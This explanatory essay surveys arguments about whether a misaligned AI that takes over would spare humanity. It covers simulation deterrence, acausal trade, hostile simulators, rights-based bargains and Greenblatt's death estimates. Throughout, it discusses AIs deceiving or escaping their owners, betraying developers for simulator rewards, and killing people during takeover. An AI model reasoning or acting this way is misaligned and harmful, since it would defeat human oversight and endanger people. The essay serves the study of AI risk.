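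Dai answered that people today might honour the child's vow because they are unsure about morality and think they may owe something to their former selves, but he doubted that future people would think this. He also argued that each extra dollar is worth less to people now than the one before, partly because they use up their best opportunities to spend it, so a rich adult hardly notices losing $100. Future utilitarians would spend resources directly on what they value, and Dai expected the last unit to be worth as much to them as the first. One part in a hundred million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies is 200 galaxies, and someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would see giving them up as an enormous loss, however many galaxies were left.

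Dai's argument is strong if everyone in the civilisation has come to think this way. Matolcsi's argument needs only a small minority who haven't and who still control some resources. He considers that everybody's values might converge on maximising total welfare, or that dissenters might be unable to act on theirs, and says such a future doesn't sound very glorious to him. That may be a good reason to prefer a more varied future, but it isn't evidence that one will come about.

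Turchin replied to Dai that a young AI also won't know whether people will keep their word, so it will put the chance at 0.5 and still find the deal worthwhile. If 0.5 is right, the arithmetic supports him. With a payment of ten planets, the AI spares people if its chance of being a copy, assuming that people keep the promise, is more than 1 in 11. This threshold rises to 1 in 6 if the chance that they keep it is 0.5, and to 10 in 11 if that chance is 1%. However, not knowing whether people will keep a promise doesn't make the chance 0.5. Weatherson similarly denied that ignorance about who one is justifies an exact credence. The AI will also have read a great deal about which promises people keep.

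### What a published promise tells the AI

Matolcsi wrote his post mainly so that an AI might read it. He expected it to give a misaligned AI reasonably strong evidence that civilisations like ours, when they doubt their own alignment plans, will promise to run simulations. Turchin also wrote his essay for an AI to read, and guesses that publishing it raises humanity's chance of survival by about 1%. He expects an AI that wants to improve itself to read everything people have written about AI. He worries that the AI might take much of this literature as advice, because it describes how an AI could deceive its owners, escape and seize power.

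The AI has to infer from a post like Matolcsi's both that people in the successful branches made similar promises and that they then kept them.

The first inference is easy if many civilisations would write the same thing. Matolcsi thinks the proposal is natural, since several people had already suggested versions of it. But the more natural the idea is, the less an AI learns from any one post. If the AI could already predict that 99% of such civilisations would publish the proposal, it learns very little from finding it. Nelson's second promise relied on this, because it was meant to work even if nobody wrote down its terms.

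The second inference is harder because publishing a promise like this takes almost no effort, and frightened people have a reason to make it whether or not they would keep it. Suppose the AI starts with a 10% credence that successful civilisations follow through. If 90% of the civilisations that would follow through publish a promise first, compared with 30% of those that wouldn't, finding a promise raises the AI's credence to 25%. If both kinds publish equally often, it stays at 10%. A promise is therefore good evidence only if people who wouldn't follow through are less likely to publish one. A record of people keeping burdensome promises after they had stopped benefiting from them would be better evidence.

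Matolcsi eventually promised something more limited than the plan. If humanity wins and he is still alive, he will remember how frightening it was not to know. If no unforeseen objection has come up, and the plan requires giving up only a small share of the universe, he will argue for something like it and spend a significant fraction of his own resources on it if necessary. He invited others to leave similar promises under his post or click to agree. More signatures help if the signers mean it, but clicking to agree is even easier than writing a post.

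Matolcsi also thought that if humans' decision to pay is evidence that survivors elsewhere decide the same, then the decision itself is in some sense part of what saves people. Soares compared this to a child who sees a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says that he would do it too if he were big and strong. The child's decision may have a little in common with the fireman's, but the child deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for rescuers from a very different civilisation, but not for genetic copies of people alive today, whose decisions he expected to correlate strongly with those of the originals.

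A post written in 2024 gives the AI a good deal of evidence about what near-copies of the post's author would do, but much less about what aliens would do.

### Simulators who would reward the opposite

An AI that expects simulators to reward some kind of conduct still has to work out which kind. Pascal's wager faces a similar objection. Pascal argued that it is worth believing in God even if his existence is uncertain, because the possible reward is infinite. Critics answer that a different god might reward disbelief, and nothing in the argument shows which god to bet on. Similarly, some simulators might give ten planets to an AI that spares everyone, and others might give them to one that kills everyone.

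Even a few simulators of the second kind can change the AI's decision. In the earlier example, where the AI assigned 80% to indifferent simulators, it gained 0.4 planets on average by sparing people and gave up 0.16. If simulators who reward a massacre with ten planets make up more than 2.4% of the total, the AI does better by killing everyone.

Turchin considers that an AI might dismiss this kind of wager by ignoring every small chance of a large reward, to protect itself from blackmail. He answers that the chance of being in a simulation isn't small, and may be above 0.99 if the AI accepts Bostrom's reasoning. But the wager depends on the chance of a reward for sparing people, and he put the chance of a test of violence towards an AI's creators at only 0.005.

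The AI could also decide that the possible rewards cancel out. Turchin replies that an AI that spares people can still change its mind. This is a good reason to wait, but Matolcsi's plan requires the AI to give up that option by changing its code, so Turchin's argument also counts against the plan.

Matolcsi's argument depends on who would want to simulate an AI on the verge of taking over the Earth. He thinks the AI would first consider the Earth's own descendants, either humans with an aligned AI or a misaligned AI that won. He expects the humans to have at least as good a reason as the misaligned AI to simulate that moment, and probably a better one. If so, the AI should think its simulators are at least as likely to be friendly to humans as humanity was to win. He admits he may be underestimating how many others have reasons to simulate our world. If there are many, the AI might become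 so unsure what simulators want that it ignores them, or it might obey the most likely ones, who may not be friendly.

One commenter asked why a victorious paperclip maximiser wouldn't run its own simulations and reward young AIs for changing their goals to making paperclips. Matolcsi again answered that humans would outbid it for the Earth, but that doesn't settle what the young AI should do about the rest of the universe.

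Another commenter thought the likeliest simulators might not be descended from humans. In his made-up example, the ancient relatives of crocodiles had a 20% chance of eventually producing a civilisation with a friendly AI, whereas humans arise in 5% of worlds and produce such an AI in 0.01% of worlds. The crocodiles' successors would then control 2,000 times as many worlds as humanity's, and a sensible AI might commit itself to finding out what they wanted. He also asked whether humans should stop being cruel to crows, in case some world's crows evolved into simulators.

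Matolcsi agreed that the argument gives people a little extra reason to treat animals well. But he thought the case for sparing humans was much stronger, because some people who survive the arrival of advanced AI will remember fearing for their families and wishing somebody had made such a promise. No crow living 50 million years ago wished for simulations that would make primates treat crows well. His answer weakens the parallel with crows, but it doesn't deal with simulators who control far more worlds and want something else. They would be a problem only if their demands conflicted with sparing people, since an AI that can satisfy both groups of simulators while giving up little has a reason to do so.

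Greenblatt thought the number of possible simulators didn't matter to an AI that values resources roughly linearly and considers its policy across all worlds. Only simulators who reward killing people reduce what such an AI gains by sparing them, so the opposing rewards don't cancel out if these simulators are rarer or offer less than those who reward sparing people. A specific promise from people with a known motive is some evidence that they are rarer or offer less, but the AI can't observe how many simulators keep their offers secret.

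### Hostile simulators

If people can influence an AI through its beliefs about simulators, others can too. Paul Christiano raised a version of this worry in 2016 about the universal prior, a formal rule for assigning probabilities to explanations before seeing any evidence. The rule treats every computer program as a possible source of one's observations and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs describe whole universes in which intelligent beings might evolve. Christiano argued that these beings could produce output that matches what somebody is observing, then change it at an important moment to suit their own ends. A predictor that used the universal prior might give their output enough weight to be misled.

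Yudkowsky's page on distant superintelligences, also from 2016, describes a similar danger for an AI that obeys whoever most probably sends its commands. In November 2024, Matolcsi argued that the worry about the universal prior is a special case of a simpler argument. An AI that takes seriously the chance that it is simulated has a reason to care what its simulators want, however it estimates that chance, so the danger doesn't depend on weighting programs by length.

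Suppose developers build an AI that does what they want, but it will change its behaviour for any simulator who might plausibly reward it. A hostile simulator could create many copies of that AI and reward those that turned against their developers. The original might then betray its developers for a reward that it will never receive. Such an AI could be vulnerable even if it wanted nothing for itself, because the simulator could offer to help or threaten to hurt people outside the simulation.

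Some commenters on Matolcsi's post thought that this made the approach self-defeating. One argued that an AI that accepts such arguments will give in to anyone who makes one, so it would never take over the world. Another thought developers would have to build this weakness into an AI deliberately, and that others would exploit it with horrible consequences. The objection is stronger against Nelson's threat than against Matolcsi's offer, because an AI can refuse all threats and still accept trades that leave it with more of what it wants. But it still has to judge who is likely to keep their side of a trade, and it can misjudge hostile simulators as easily as friendly ones.

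Competition could also force simulators to offer the AI more. Greenblatt expected them to outbid each other for an AI this easy to influence, until none of them was getting an especially good deal.

Turchin worries about a more ordinary version of this attack, in which hackers influence future AIs just by publishing text for them to read. He says he wrote his own message partly to prevent this, by making any AI that read it benevolent before another message could reach it. But a later author can also claim to have written the final message.

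Developers can't easily keep the deterrent and remove the danger. If they train their AI to ignore simulators, hostile simulators will find it harder to turn it against them. But if the AI turns out to be misaligned and takes over, it may ignore friendly simulators as well. Developers would have to choose before knowing whether the AI was aligned.

### Why each side must predict the other

In a trade between branches, sparing people makes sense for the AI only if the reward from the survivors depends on its choice. If they rewarded the AI whatever it did, or never rewarded it, it would do best to kill everyone. Neither side can observe what the other does, so the survivors have to predict the AI's choice, and the AI has to predict that they will do so.

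The predictions don't have to be perfect. Suppose humans succeed in a share f of branches, and pay R planets in each when they predict that the AI would spare people. They predict correctly with probability a, whichever choice the AI makes. An AI that spares people receives an average of f × a × R, and one that kills them receives f × (1 − a) × R because of the survivors' mistakes. If sparing people costs the AI one planet in each of the other branches, it gains by sparing them when:

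f × (2a − 1) × R > 1 − f

If f is 10% and the survivors offer ten planets, they have to be right more than 95% of the time, but if they offer a hundred, they only have to be right more than 54.5% of the time. If they are right only half the time, no offer will work, because the AI is as likely to receive the planets for killing people as for sparing them.

Greenblatt saw a problem with the AI's half of this. The AI gives up the most by sparing people during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be very good at predicting distant humans. In that case, the survivors would know that its early choices didn't depend on theirs, and the AI would know that they knew, so no trade would take place. He thought a binding and well-specified commitment from humanity might help, because the AI could more easily predict people who had already said what they would do. But people in other branches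 would have to make similar commitments, and Dai doubts that anyone can make a binding one.

The AI could put off its decision until it was better at predicting. One commenter suggested that it might leave people alive until it could run powerful simulations of its own, and kill them then if the trade turned out to be bad. It would then not have to leave them sunlight for billions of years. However, it would already have kept them alive through its early expansion, and Greenblatt thinks that is when it gives up most of what it loses by sparing them. It would also be much harder to fool by then, so Matolcsi's simulations would have less influence on it.

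Simulations are therefore better suited to influencing a young AI, which can't rule them out, while trade works better with a mature AI, which can predict what survivors would do. People running the simulations don't have to predict the AI because they can watch what its copy does. Matolcsi thought it about 50% likely that survivors would have to run some kind of simulation even in a pure trade, to find out which AIs spare people, in which case his plan and the trade would be effectively the same.

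### Paying an AI whose goals nobody knows

The survivors must predict that an AI would spare people and also give it something it wants. Soares objected that they wouldn't know what it wanted. One misaligned AI might make paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors would struggle to work out which kind had killed the people in other branches.

Matolcsi replied that this isn't a problem when the survivors run simulations, because they can examine the AI they have to reward. For a trade without simulated copies, he proposed that they sample from the goals that human-built AIs were likely to have had. He thought they could do this fairly easily by simulating how people build such AIs. The trade can then work for every kind of AI, as with the quantum randomizer, if the survivors pick each kind about as often as it wins.

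The sample only needs to be roughly accurate. Suppose paperclip maximisers win in 2% of the branches where humans fail, but the survivors choose them only 0.2% of the time. The paperclip maximisers then receive a tenth of what they would get from an accurate sample, so the survivors would have to offer ten times as much to make the trade worthwhile. Whether a particular AI accepts depends on how well it expects the survivors to guess its goal. If it expects them never to think of that goal, it has no reason to spare anyone. Matolcsi was a little worried that he had got this argument wrong, because he finds acausal reasoning hard. If he had, he would fall back on simulations.

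Another participant argued that guessing would undermine the simulations too. The survivors can imagine far more worlds than they can simulate, so they will probably never simulate most real worlds exactly. An ideal reasoner that starts from the universal prior could tell a perfect copy of its world from a very good one. If no simulator had happened to reproduce its exact surroundings, it could correctly conclude that it was in base reality. The participant acknowledged that a reasoner with limited computing power couldn't make such fine distinctions, and wasn't sure how far the argument applied to such a reasoner.

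## Reasons that do not depend on human simulators

Even an AI that was certain no human civilisation ever solved alignment could have selfish reasons to spare people. Humans might be useful to it, other powerful agents might object to their deaths, or the gain from killing them might be too small to justify any risk. Turchin collected such reasons, alongside his simulation arguments, in *Message to Any Future AI*. He considers the message a last defence against an AI that people have failed to align, catch or confine.

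### Turchin's forty arguments

Turchin's messages are of five kinds:

1. Explanations of why an AI with any goal at all would do better by obeying people, keeping them alive and letting them switch it off. For example, it may have misunderstood its goal, and if it kills its makers it will never learn the correct version.
2. "AI Easter eggs", which make the AI doubt its picture of reality. These include the simulation arguments he builds on Nelson's, and the suggestion that the universe might need human consciousness in order to exist.
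3. "Philosophical landmines", problems so hard that they might halt an AI that tried to solve them.
4. A deal called "AI elf", in which people create the AI and it repays them by being benevolent.
5. Reasons why living people are worth more to the AI than the atoms in their bodies.

The "AI elf" deal puts the AI in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker after she has reached the city. Turchin prints a letter from Vladimir Slepnev objecting to an early version on the grounds that both sides must verify such a deal before accepting it. People haven't verified that the AI would repay them, so it has no incentive to do so. Turchin argues that each AI owes its existence to the developers who chose to build it, since others would have built a different one. But this gives the AI a reason to repay them only if they could have predicted whether it would.

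Turchin counts around 40 arguments in all, which he describes as independent. If they are, and each has a 1% chance of persuading an AI, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Turchin himself estimates that the whole message has around a 1% chance of working, which would mean an average chance of about 0.025% for each of 40 independent arguments.

The arguments probably aren't independent. Many of them work only if the AI acts on a small chance of a large gain or loss, so an AI that ignores small chances would dismiss all of those. Several others depend on the idea that consciousness has a special role in physics. Turchin includes weak arguments on purpose, hoping that one will succeed if the rest fail. Slepnev thought that even a mildly superhuman AI could quickly dismiss most of the arguments, and he advised dropping the ones about ghosts and UFOs.

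Turchin's main calculation multiplies three guesses to get a 0.005 chance that a simulator is testing the AI for violence towards its creators. The product is right if each guess assumes that the earlier ones hold. He concludes that the AI should invest at least 0.5% of its resources in not being switched off, but this should be "at most 0.5%". If the AI would lose everything by being switched off, removing a 0.5% risk justifies using up to 0.5% of its resources, and it would rather use less. Benevolence that takes a millionth of its resources uses 5,000 times less than this limit.

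This margin disappears if the AI cares much less about simulated outcomes than about real ones. If it values the simulated future a ten-thousandth as much, the expected loss falls to 0.005 × 0.0001, or half a millionth. The AI would then give up twice as much by being benevolent as it expects to lose by refusing, so it refuses.

The testers in this calculation could also be AIs. Turchin expects self-improving AIs to test their successors in simulations, and mature AIs to simulate the creation of other AIs to estimate which kinds they will meet in space. An AI that wants a loyal successor has an obvious reason to check how the simulated AI treats its creators, but one that is only gathering statistics has much less reason to care.

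### What human atoms are worth

Turchin estimates how much material an AI would give up by sparing people. He assumes that each person could live in a space station with 10 tonnes of material per resident. By his figures, the International Space Station has about 50 tonnes per crew member, but he expects an AI to build more efficiently. Housing everyone would take about 100 billion tonnes. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, and he counts it as half of the easily reachable solid material in the inner Solar System. Housing everyone would therefore use less than one part in 100 billion of that material.

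Turchin calls this the price of human atoms, but most of the material is for a habitat. The bodies weigh no more than a billion tonnes, or 1% of the total. The calculation also assumes that people have left the Earth. An AI that left the planet untouched would give up half of the available material, and Turchin acknowledges that early on, this way of sparing people requires the largest sacrifice. He points out that lifting material out of the Earth's gravity is hard, so the AI might do better to mine asteroids. But if it is in a hurry to surround the Sun with solar collectors, he thinks it will destroy the planet.

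In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth would take more than preserving people in a shelter, but probably still less than a billionth of those resources. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

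Yudkowsky agrees that sparing Earth would take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, but he doesn't think this gives it a reason to do so. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he imagines a shell of collectors around the Sun with a hole that lets about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light through to Earth. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault doesn't send people $77.18 just because he can afford to.

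The comparison shows that an AI would need a reason to spare people even if doing so took few of its resources, but it leaves open whether a weak reason would be enough. Arnault might well give up $77 if he thought he would get $100 back. The discussion in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* makes clear that Yudkowsky's conclusion is about superintelligences that don't care about people.

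### What people could do for an AI

In its early days, the AI would need people to generate its electricity and keep its computers working. Turchin argues that this protects people during the period when they are most dangerous to the AI, because killing them would also shut it down. By the time it no longer needs them, he expects it to have spread through machines that nobody can destroy, so it would not need to kill people for its own safety. He thinks any period in which the AI no longer needed people but they could still destroy it would be very short.

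Turchin also suggests later uses for people, such as sorting rubbish or helping the AI simulate human history to estimate what kinds of AI other species have built. Slepnev replied that arguments from intellectual value would save only a handful of people, as laboratory animals. Soares goes further in *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), where he expects a sufficiently capable AI to take people apart and rearrange their atoms into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and he thinks the remaining ones are there because some people enjoy having them around.

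The economic principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, might seem to answer Soares. Suppose an AI can make 100 machine parts or do 100 inspections in an hour, while a person can make one part or do two inspections. An inspection takes the AI as long as making one part, but takes the person only as long as making half a part. If the AI pays her three-quarters of a part for each inspection, she earns 1.5 parts an hour instead of one. The AI pays 1.5 parts for two inspections, and can make two parts in the time it saves.

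However, this only shows that the AI does better by trading with her than by ignoring her. It might do better still by taking what she has. Suppose the land and energy she lives on would let the AI make three more parts an hour. Her inspections save it two, so it would lose by keeping her alive even if she worked for nothing. The principle assumes that each side keeps its own resources, and after a takeover nobody could make the AI respect that. Yudkowsky's essay considers whether people could trade labour for sunlight. The same difficulty arises there, because the labour would have to be worth more to the AI than the sunlight.

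### Putting off an irreversible act

Turchin's point that killing everyone is irreversible applies even if the AI can't yet think of any use for people, because it might discover one later. He advises it to wait at least until it has finished improving itself. Waiting would also let it postpone working out whether it is in a simulation or whether aliens are watching, which might take a great deal of computing power when it has little. By the time it has the answers, the Earth may be a negligible share of its resources.

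However, the AI can keep much of the option of using people later without keeping them alive. Suppose it estimates a one-in-a-million chance that people will turn out to be useful, in which case they would be worth a thousandth of all its resources. Keeping the option open is then worth a billionth of its resources, which may be enough to justify sparing them. But if brain scans and stored DNA would preserve 99% of that value, keeping people alive as well is worth only another 100-billionth of its resources. Turchin recommends a similar fallback. If the AI has to kill people, he asks it to freeze or scan their brains first so that it can restore them later.

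Waiting is also irreversible in some ways. If the AI delays its expansion by a year, it permanently loses the chance to reach about three galaxies, on Ord's figures. It can avoid most of this loss by expanding while leaving people alone, but then it has to make sure that they don't build a rival.

### Judgement by other powerful agents

An AI that conquers the Earth might one day meet other AIs as powerful as itself. In 2007 J. Storrs Hall wrote the preface to his book *Beyond AI* as an open letter to future AIs, urging them to keep the consciences that people had given them because this would help them cooperate with other AIs. Turchin cites the letter as a forerunner of his own message. He thinks alien AIs might distrust an AI that had turned on its creators, and that its own descendants might distrust it too.

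In "Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification", Bostrom had already considered relying on distant AIs. If developers have to build an AI before they know how to give it good goals, they could try, as a last resort, to make it follow the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere in the multiverse, in the hope that some of them have better goals. Giving the AI "porous" values would make it easier for those AIs to influence. It would want something that distant agents can provide using very few resources, which they could offer in exchange for its cooperation. The AI would work out what they were likely to want from it without any messages passing between them.

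Bostrom's proposal still requires developers to install a particular kind of goal, which an AI that already wants only paperclips doesn't have. Turchin's version requires less, because the paperclip maximiser only has to think that another AI might observe it and that a good reputation would help it make more paperclips.

In "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" (2024), Bostrom considers a wider range of possible judges. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whoever has the most influence at the largest scale. The host might consist of superintelligences built by other civilisations, the operators of a simulation, or a divine being. He argues that it may have its own norms, and that people have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms.

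Bostrom's advice is for the people who build AI. It gives a misaligned AI a reason to spare them only if the host disapproves of killing one's makers and the AI would gain by staying on good terms with the host. Neither assumption is absurd, but there is no direct evidence for either.

Unlike Nelson's deterrent, judgement by other agents doesn't require humans to succeed at alignment or anyone to keep a promise, and it could restrain an AI that cares only about base reality. However, nobody has told the AI what these agents want.

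Even a slight chance that other powers would object to an AI killing people could be reason enough to spare them, if no power would approve of the killing. Suppose the AI expects a tenth of all the resources it will ever have to come from dealings with other powers, and would lose 1% of that tenth, or a thousandth of the total, if they objected. If sparing people takes a billionth of the total, the AI should do it if the chance of objection is more than one in a million. But some powers might prefer a partner that wastes nothing on the weak. If they would reward a massacre as heavily as others would punish it, the chance of objection has to exceed the chance of approval by more than one in a million. An AI that has never met any of these powers may have no idea which chance is larger.

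Superintelligences that can inspect each other's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, would also have better ways to judge each other. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI that keeps deals only with those who can tell whether it will keep them. It compares this AI to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. Like the mechanics, an alien superintelligence could tell whether the AI would be honest with it, so it could trust the AI even after learning that the AI had killed its makers. The alien superintelligence might also have killed its own makers.

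### Selling people to aliens

Aliens might also want people for their own sake and pay the AI for them. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners. He left this out of the post because people who ask why an AI would kill us usually want to know why it wouldn't leave us alone or trade with us directly.

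A sale of this kind might not save anyone in the ordinary sense. One participant in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that some buyers might just be curious about humans. Others might care about humanity but prefer a copy stored at the moment of takeover to a civilisation that had spent millions of years in poor conditions. Stored copies would also suit an AI that didn't yet know who its buyers were, because it could offer them to many kinds of buyer and rebuild the Solar System for any that wanted people living in it.

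Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that was about as bad for them as death. He expects most of the effort to keep people alive to come from wanting to give them what they want, and keeping them physically alive doesn't take many more resources than storing them. His argument applies better to kind buyers than to curious ones. The two groups also don't have to compete for the same copies, so the AI could sell copies to curious buyers and still keep people alive because kind buyers want that.

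People can disagree somewhat about what counts as survival. Greenblatt counts uploading someone without her consent as death, unless she would be fine with it on reflection. The other participant thought many people might come to accept being uploaded once they understood their situation.

### Bargains while people still have power

People could also bargain with an AI before it takes over. In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein describe relations between humans and misaligned AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off at peace, but each has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. AIs could then get some of what they want by trading, and if either side started a war, both would lose the trade they expected in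 the future.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a misaligned AI can earn 40 units of what it wants by trading under human law. A successful takeover would bring it 100 units, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. It will keep the peace if its chance of winning is below 40%. If the law let it earn 70 units, it would keep the peace as long as its chance was below 70%. But if it is certain to win, it will attack unless people give it all 100 units.

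Legal rights can therefore protect people only while people can still make the outcome of a war uncertain. They might do this with weapons, control over electricity and computer chips, or help from other AIs that benefit from the same laws. Comparative advantage is also more useful before a takeover than after one, because courts and police can stop the AI from taking people's land.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a case where both sides badly want a deal. A company is negotiating with its AI and knows that a reckless competitor will finish another AI in two months. The competitor's AI would destroy both humanity and the company's AI. The company's AI has a strong reason to promise good behaviour in return for its release, but its developers still can't tell a real commitment from a lie. If the AI offered them tools for checking its honesty, they couldn't tell whether those tools worked either.

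*If Anyone Builds It* allows that weaker AIs may keep their deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. The worry is that a smarter version of the AI will feel no more bound by those deals than most adults do by promises they made at age four. Salib and Goldstein's proposal partly avoids this problem because it depends on many small trades instead of one promise about the distant future. If the AI breaks its word, people can withhold the next trade, but this matters to the AI only while it still needs something from them.

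### Killing in order to win

Most estimates of how much an AI would lose by sparing people are for an AI that has already taken over. Before then, it may lose far more by sparing them. Suppose that killing most people would raise its chance of taking over from 98% to 99%. In expectation, it would gain 1% of everything it hopes to own, which is ten million times the billionth it might lose by sparing people afterwards. Turchin recognises this problem, and estimates that being switched off would be a billion times worse for a young AI than losing the use of people's atoms.

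He answers that killing people is a bad way for an AI to avoid being switched off, because the attempt would provoke more resistance. The AI could instead make itself indestructible, after which it would have nothing to fear from people. Until then, it could win their cooperation by selling them medicines against ageing.

Soares thinks people would remain a threat even after losing. A humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, and he expects it to be easier for the AI to take people apart than to monitor them well enough to stop them. A commenter replied that the AI could guard each person with several superintelligent police for far less than a trillionth of its resources. Paul Christiano agreed that the danger from people would be negligible for a very powerful AI. In his comment on Soares's post, he was more concerned about three other situations:

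- Several powerful AIs may be fighting each other. Growing a few days faster does almost nothing for the AIs as a group, but it could decide which of them gets the largest share. Christiano considers this the likeliest reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
- A weak AI may kill many people while taking over. For example, it may carry out threats to make people back down, or have no other reliable way to make sure they aren't dangerous.
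- An AI may want something besides resources. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, be unwilling to wait, or dislike people.

An outside offer can help with the last of these if it is large enough to compete with what the AI wants. It is much less likely to help in a war between AIs, where an AI that stops to protect people could lose everything to one that doesn't.

Greenblatt debated the second situation with several commenters. One expected an AI that was only a little smarter than humanity to release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without people, since this would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replied that gaining control gradually might work better, because a massacre could provoke a stronger response, and that by the time the AI could kill everyone safely, it might not need to. He compared takeovers to coups,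 which often involve surprisingly little bloodshed. Commenters objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, and an AI may not.

Greenblatt acknowledges that takeover itself could kill almost nobody or most people. He expects the danger to grow with the number of rogue AIs, because at least one of them would then be more likely to benefit from mass deaths. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

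### How many people would die

Christiano thought a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but he described the chance as "more like a 50% than a 99%". Greenblatt's estimates also assume that misaligned AIs have taken over. His definition of takeover excludes cases where AIs gain power through deals with humans that they mostly honour, so it leaves out the kind of peace that Salib and Goldstein hope for.

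| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that it kills a large share of people, including the cases where it kills everyone |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance that it kills many |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

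Redwood Research gives about a 25% chance of extinction and estimates that in the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average. The expected share of people killed is about 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or 51%, which Greenblatt rounds to 50%. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, and he doesn't think moderate changes to these numbers should affect what anyone does.

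The estimate for industrial expansion depends on how likely AIs are to have at least a small motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt originally put this at 85%, but that figure combines instrumental reasons with kindness. In a later comment on the post, he separated the two. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about people to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping them alive. If the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for something else, he gave a 75% chance that trade would make spending that much worthwhile.

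The second figure includes ordinary trade with aliens as well as acausal trade. How much it adds depends on the chance that its conditions hold, which he didn't estimate. If kindness and trade are independent, the combined chance of a sufficient motive is:

| Chance that the conditions for trade hold | Chance that kindness or trade is enough |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 100% | 84% |

Instrumental reasons could therefore account for more than half of the total, or none. They also aren't fully independent of kindness. Greenblatt agreed that if humans, after reflection, wouldn't want to rescue other humans, this would be evidence against both trade and kindness.

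Commenters gave much lower figures than Greenblatt, mainly because they expected few agents anywhere to care about what living humans want. One put the chance that an AI would care about people at 1%, the chance of successful trade with humans in other branches at 1%, and the chance that aliens would provide a reason at 5% to 10%. Another doubted that kindness had more than about a 25% chance of saving people, and put the chance for trade above 1% only because they might be wrong about the whole subject.

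Another objection to relying on an AI's kindness doesn't apply to payment. One commenter, who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of his fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a world with people in it and still choose an extra galaxy over the Earth. Greenblatt replied that he meant a stronger kind of caring, where the AI will give up a small share of its resources however many it has. He thinks humans often care in this way, and that most wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy. By contrast, if aliens pay a paperclip maximiser in paperclips to spare people, it doesn't have to care about them. It only has to compare the number of paperclips it receives with the number it gives up.

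Either kind of motive can still fail. Greenblatt's examples are AIs too impatient to accept a delay, AIs locked in an industrial race, and AIs that never get around to such a small priority. Impatience weakens instrumental reasons even more if the reward comes from aliens the AI won't meet for millions of years.

Greenblatt doesn't expect a very small motive of either kind to prevent many of the deaths caused by the takeover itself. The AI would have to care about people a great deal, or expect a very large reward for sparing them, before it accepted a lower chance of winning.
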